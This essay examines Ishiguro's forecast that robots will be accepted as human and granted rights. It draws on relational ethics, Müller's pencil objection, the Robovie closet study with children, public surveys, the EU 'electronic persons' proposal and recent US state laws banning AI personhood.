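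Like them, Ishiguro starts from the view that nobody can verify another's consciousness. But Gunkel does not want robots to become human beings. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he argues for changing the categories of person and thing instead of moving robots from one to the other, as 王 (2026) explains in *该不该给AI发身份证？* ("Should AI be given identity cards?"). Ishiguro is closer to this view when he talks of a new species than when he talks of robots being accepted as human. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, asks whether basing robots' standing on how humans relate to them moves past human chauvinism. That worry applies even more to Ishiguro, whose robots would have to gain acceptance by seeming human.

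The best-known objection comes from Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*. He reconstructs the relational argument like this:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

Müller then replaces the robots with pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care, so by the same reasoning his pencils would have moral status, which is close to absurd. Replacing the individual with a group doesn't help. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask outsiders to respect its pencils and customs, but not to conclude that pencils matter for their own sake. Müller says that such objects have at most a "derived moral status", in that anyone who stamps on his pencil wrongs him. Gabriel's indirect debt to the Geminoid is much the same.

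Japan has similar customs. Some temples and shrines hold memorial services for worn-out sewing needles, which people place in soft tofu. The participants show the needles gratitude and care without supposing that needles have rights.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer the general charge of relativism by saying that moral status, once a community has established it, is a stable social fact that individuals cannot change at will. This explains why one man's fondness for his pencils would not give them moral status, but it does not rule out that status in the society of pencil-worshippers, whose belief could be as stable as any other.

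Ishiguro has a reply that they lack, because he makes interaction with humans the condition for rights, and a pencil cannot interact with anyone. This excludes the pencil, but Müller could choose another object. A Tamagotchi, the electronic pet that Japanese children began carrying in 1996, calls for food and attention and dies if its owner neglects it. It interacts with people, and many children felt responsible for theirs, yet it has no better claim to moral standing than the pencil.

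Ishiguro could ask for more than simple interaction. The philosopher John Danaher proposes that if a robot performs roughly as well as a being that people agree has moral status, people should give the robot the same status. A Tamagotchi would fail this test, though a much better android might pass. Müller replies that people could have good grounds for believing a robot has moral status and still be wrong, especially since engineers can design robots to create that belief. Ishiguro's androids are an obvious case, because he builds them to produce a human-like presence.

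Müller thinks researchers should use a machine's behaviour, together with its inner structure, to work out whether it can feel pain. Interaction with people could therefore count in favour of Ishiguro's robots if it is evidence of something further, such as the capacity to feel pain. It would not show that acceptance alone makes a robot human.

### When people refuse acceptance

Müller argues that if a society's belief can give a being moral status, it is hard to see why its disbelief could not take that status away. His example is a society that thinks red-haired women have no moral status. Nobody else would conclude that the women really lack it. Coeckelbergh's point about stable social facts makes the difficulty worse, because the exclusion of a caste or a race can be very stable.

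Gunkel and Coeckelbergh see their approach as a remedy for such exclusion because it exposes how powerful groups have dictated who counts. They want mutual recognition to replace domination. Levinas gives them some basis for this, since in his view the red-haired woman makes a demand on her neighbours whether or not they admit it. But this means her claim does not depend on their acceptance, and Ishiguro's remarks about recognition by society do not include any claim of that kind.

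Ishiguro could still make the weaker claim that acceptance is enough to make something human but is not necessary. Citizenship works this way, since states grant it to some people by naturalisation while others have it from birth. Müller overlooks this possibility when he says that if a belief can confer status, it must also be able to remove it.

That would protect the red-haired women but leave the robots in a weaker position. Many states can revoke naturalisation, and a society that had accepted robots could change its mind, for example if it came to find them detrimental. If the robots' standing rested only on acceptance, withdrawing that acceptance would not wrong them.

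## How people and lawmakers have responded to claims for robots

If robots are to get their standing from acceptance, as Ishiguro expects, then what people have been willing to accept so far matters. Ishiguro helped run one of the best-known studies of this with Kahn, Kanda and other colleagues. Their 2012 paper, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, reported how 90 children reacted when an experimenter shut a protesting robot in a closet.

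### The robot in the closet

Robovie is a wheeled humanoid robot that Kanda and Ishiguro developed at the ATR institute. It has two arms and a head but is clearly a machine. The children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, came from a pool of volunteers at the University of Washington. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, which shook hands, said it was interested in coral, complimented the child's shoes but got the colour wrong, and asked for a hug. The two then played a guessing game.

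Midway through the game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that being put in the closet didn't matter to it. Robovie said the remark hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being in the closet, but the experimenter put it there anyway. Another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

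Robovie could not have done all this by itself. Hidden operators controlled it over a wireless network, both to give it abilities that a future robot might have and to give every child nearly the same session. Towards the end of the interview, the researcher said that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie. This was true, but 81% of the participants disagreed, so most of them were judging what they took to be an independent machine.

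These are the percentages of children who gave each answer:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Robovie was right that ending its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
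| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Robovie should get paid if it teaches all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |

Most of the children wanted people to treat Robovie fairly, but they also thought a person could own and sell it, which is roughly how people treat dogs. The children did not see Robovie as a mere object. All of them said it would be fine to put a broom in the closet, while 98% objected to putting a person there.

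Children might object to Robovie being put in the closet simply out of good manners, so Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. A child had to say that the treatment was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where everyone treated robots that way, and that the reason was fairness to Robovie or its welfare. By this test, 31% of the children made a moral judgement on Robovie's behalf, compared with 74% for a person in the same position.

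The researchers also asked the children to imagine that aliens had landed on an Earth with robots but no people, to see whether the children thought robots mattered apart from human interests. 79% objected to the aliens crushing Robovie for recycling, and 63% objected to the aliens selling it, far more than had objected to a person selling it. These answers are harder to interpret than those about the closet, because the aliens had also forced Robovie to do their housework and some children may have sided with Earth.

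The 15-year-olds credited Robovie with less than the younger children did, and most of them thought it was acceptable to put the robot in the closet. The study had no adult group, so it cannot show whether people grow out of such beliefs, and Kahn and colleagues point out that adolescents may be the most sceptical age group.

When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% would not choose, and one called it "half living, half not". This fits Ishiguro's talk of a new species better than his prediction that people will accept robots as human beings. At one point, the researchers go against the attribution view, noting that, philosophically, robots do not have human qualities such as moral standing, and arguably never can.

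In a companion study from the same year, the robot wronged the human. Robovie misjudged how 40 undergraduates, tested one at a time, had done in a game, and denied each a $20 prize. Afterwards 65% held it accountable to some degree, less than they would have held a human but more than a vending machine. But being accountable doesn't give something rights. A court can fine a company even though nobody could hurt it, and a baby has many rights although nobody blames it for anything.

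### What adults would grant

Both studies are now dated, since chatbots can hold this sort of conversation without a hidden operator. But adults who lived with a much simpler robot showed a similar pattern. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of more than 3,000 messages in online forums for owners of AIBO, a robot dog. About 60% of the members spoke of AIBO as having mental states, and about as many treated it as a social being. They attributed moral standing to it in only 12% of the messages, for example by saying that it had rights or deserved respect. People discussing their robot dogs have little reason to bring up rights, so the 12% figure may be too low, but the gap is large.

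For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, researchers asked 1,270 internet users about eleven rights that future robots and AI systems might have. The participants mostly opposed these rights but supported protection against cruelty. They became more favourable when the researchers told them about non-human entities that already have rights.

More recent evidence concerns AI systems in general. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a survey, published in 2025, of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. Asked how likely AI systems were to have some form of "inner experience" within a decade, the researchers gave a median estimate of at least 25%, and the public gave 30%. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with experiences, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the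 environment.

That last result counts against the view that rights will follow once people attribute consciousness to a system. The question was about systems that really do have experiences, so doubts about whether they are conscious cannot explain the weak support. Ishiguro could answer that the respondents were picturing software and might feel differently about an android that looked them in the eye.

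### Europe's "electronic persons"

In 2017, the European Parliament came close to endorsing legal personhood for robots, for reasons that concerned liability and had little to do with acceptance. Members worried that robots were learning to act on their own, and that when such a robot caused harm, the existing rules might not identify anyone who had to pay. In a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, they asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several remedies. These included compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund and, last on the list, making the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

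The resolution suggested that this status might cover robots that make autonomous decisions or interact independently with other people. Ishiguro thinks such interaction entitles robots to rights, whereas the Parliament linked it to a duty to pay damages. For the time being, the Parliament wanted humans to remain responsible. It also called for special attention to emotional bonds between people and robots, especially among children, the elderly and people with disabilities, because these bonds could have serious effects. Ishiguro's forecast relies on much the same feelings.

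In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing even this modest suggestion (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). By April, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018). They called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements for distorting the Parliament's idea of robots.

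The signatories considered three legal models for an electronic person and rejected them all. If robots were natural persons, as humans are, they would hold human rights, which the signatories thought would conflict with the rights of human beings. They rejected the other two models, the company and the trust, because both rely on humans to act for them. A robot could have a human representative too, which weakens the second objection, and ERICA presumably needed one for its contract. But this raises the question of what the robot's personhood would add if humans still made the decisions.

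The Parliament later changed direction. In October 2020 it adopted three texts on AI, and the one on intellectual property specified that AI should not have legal personality, according to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*. The legal scholars Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that this was a mistake. Electronic personhood has not become EU law.

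### American laws against AI personhood

American legislators have gone further and ruled personhood out in advance. The Regulatory Review counted at least nine states with such laws or bills in June 2026. By September the count in AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) had reached twelve states since 2022. Four of them have enacted laws:

- **Idaho (2022).** The state may not grant personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". Companies keep theirs, as the text in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) makes clear.
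- **North Dakota (2023).** The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* removes much the same things from the legal definition of "person".
- **Utah (2024).** Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant or recognise the personhood of AI or of ten other kinds of thing, including weather and astronomical objects.
- **Tennessee (2026).** The word "person" in state law no longer covers AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or "any type of machine". FastDemocracy records votes of 93–2 and 26–6. The Regulatory Review still listed this as a pending bill two months after it became law.

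Elsewhere, legislators have proposed bills but not enacted them. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. Legislators have introduced others in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

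The votes are lopsided, but they are weak evidence of what the public thinks about androids. The early laws were mostly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, and AI was an afterthought. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, many share nearly identical text, and hardly anyone has organised against them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, brought the court challenge to Utah's law (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). The existing laws also changed little in practice, since AI systems already had no rights, and their main effect is to prevent judges from recognising any.

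Since 2025, legislators have targeted AI more directly. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill cited robot chief executives, chatbots standing for election and tragedies linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Others give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, appeals to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. He told reporters that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak", because a talking donkey would still not be human. Claggett therefore rejects Ishiguro's criterion directly, since in his view no improvement in an android's conversation would make it human.

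Ohio's bill also declares that no AI system shall be considered conscious. AI Frontiers objects that legislation cannot resolve a scientific debate. This seems right, because a law would not change whether a machine has experiences. By the same reasoning, a society cannot make an unconscious machine conscious by welcoming it.

### Who would pay for the damage

Legislators' most practical worry is that making a robot a legal person would protect its maker from responsibility. Representative Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to stop anyone from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* similarly described the European proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

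Suppose a company runs a thousand delivery robots and one of them injures a pedestrian, who needs care costing $1 million. Today the pedestrian can sue the company or the manufacturer. If the robot were a separate legal person and owed the damages itself, the pedestrian could collect only what the robot owned. If the company had given it $10,000, the company would lose that amount and keep the profits from the other 999 robots.

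Owners of ordinary companies can already limit their losses this way, but AI would make it much easier. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little money. Requiring each to hold a minimum amount of capital would not help much. Pooling the risk among them would also fail, because many would run on the same underlying model and a single defect could make them all cause harm at once.

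The argument is strong against personhood that comes with limited liability, but personhood doesn't have to include it. A delivery driver is a person, yet if he injures a pedestrian at work, his employer usually has to pay. Lawmakers could likewise make a robot liable without releasing its owner or manufacturer from liability.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers discusses, argue that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them liable. The threat of losing money or computing power could give an AI agent with its own goals a reason to obey the law, even if it felt nothing. Making AI systems liable might matter for future agents whose actions nobody could foresee, but it seems unnecessary for present systems because courts can hold companies strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault.

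The liability argument does not apply to the minimum protection that Ishiguro forecasts, because a rule against destroying an android would not make the android responsible for its owner's debts. The law already protects dogs from cruelty while holding their owners liable for bites.

### Too early, or the wrong forecast

Ishiguro's forecast has no date, so a refusal in 2026 cannot refute it. Some people plainly refuse for reasons that better robots would remove. For example, a teenager who thought that Robovie had no feelings might think otherwise of a machine that expressed them more convincingly.

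Others refuse for reasons that have little to do with expressiveness. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their answers, 28 of the 90 were confident that Robovie had a mind and could be a friend, but were only moderately inclined to give it moral standing. A stronger social presence might make very little difference to them. Another 29 credited Robovie with a mind, the capacity for friendship and moral standing, as Ishiguro would expect. The remaining groups were mostly sceptics, but eight children gave Robovie considerable moral standing while doubting that it had much of a mind or could be much of a friend.

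Another difficulty is that AI systems can be copied. AI Frontiers notes that if AI systems could vote, one company could produce as many voters as it liked. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of the most advanced systems makes this worse. The problem extends to androids, even though each has one body and one face. Ishiguro's current Geminoid runs on a language model, and the same model could generate speech for a hundred other bodies at once. People who accepted the Geminoid as a person would have to decide whether those other bodies were the same person or separate people.

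The recent bills also suggest that lifelike machines can provoke resistance. Ishiguro expects greater expressiveness to bring acceptance, but legislators introduced these bills faster as chatbots became more convincing. He could reply that legislators would be unlikely to forbid something nobody wanted. Wisconsin's bill would have barred AI systems from marrying, at a time when more people were forming relationships with them. The reply has some force for Wisconsin but not for Utah, where legislators also denied personhood to the weather, so a ban there need not reflect what anyone wanted.

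Ishiguro's prediction about rights is more likely to come true than his prediction that people will accept robots as human beings, and it doesn't depend on that acceptance. Children and adults have been most willing to grant robots protection from mistreatment, and the new laws don't prevent this. Idaho denies personhood to animals and AI in the same sentence, yet it punishes cruelty to animals. It could also make cruelty to androids a crime without repealing any law or requiring anyone to believe that androids are human.
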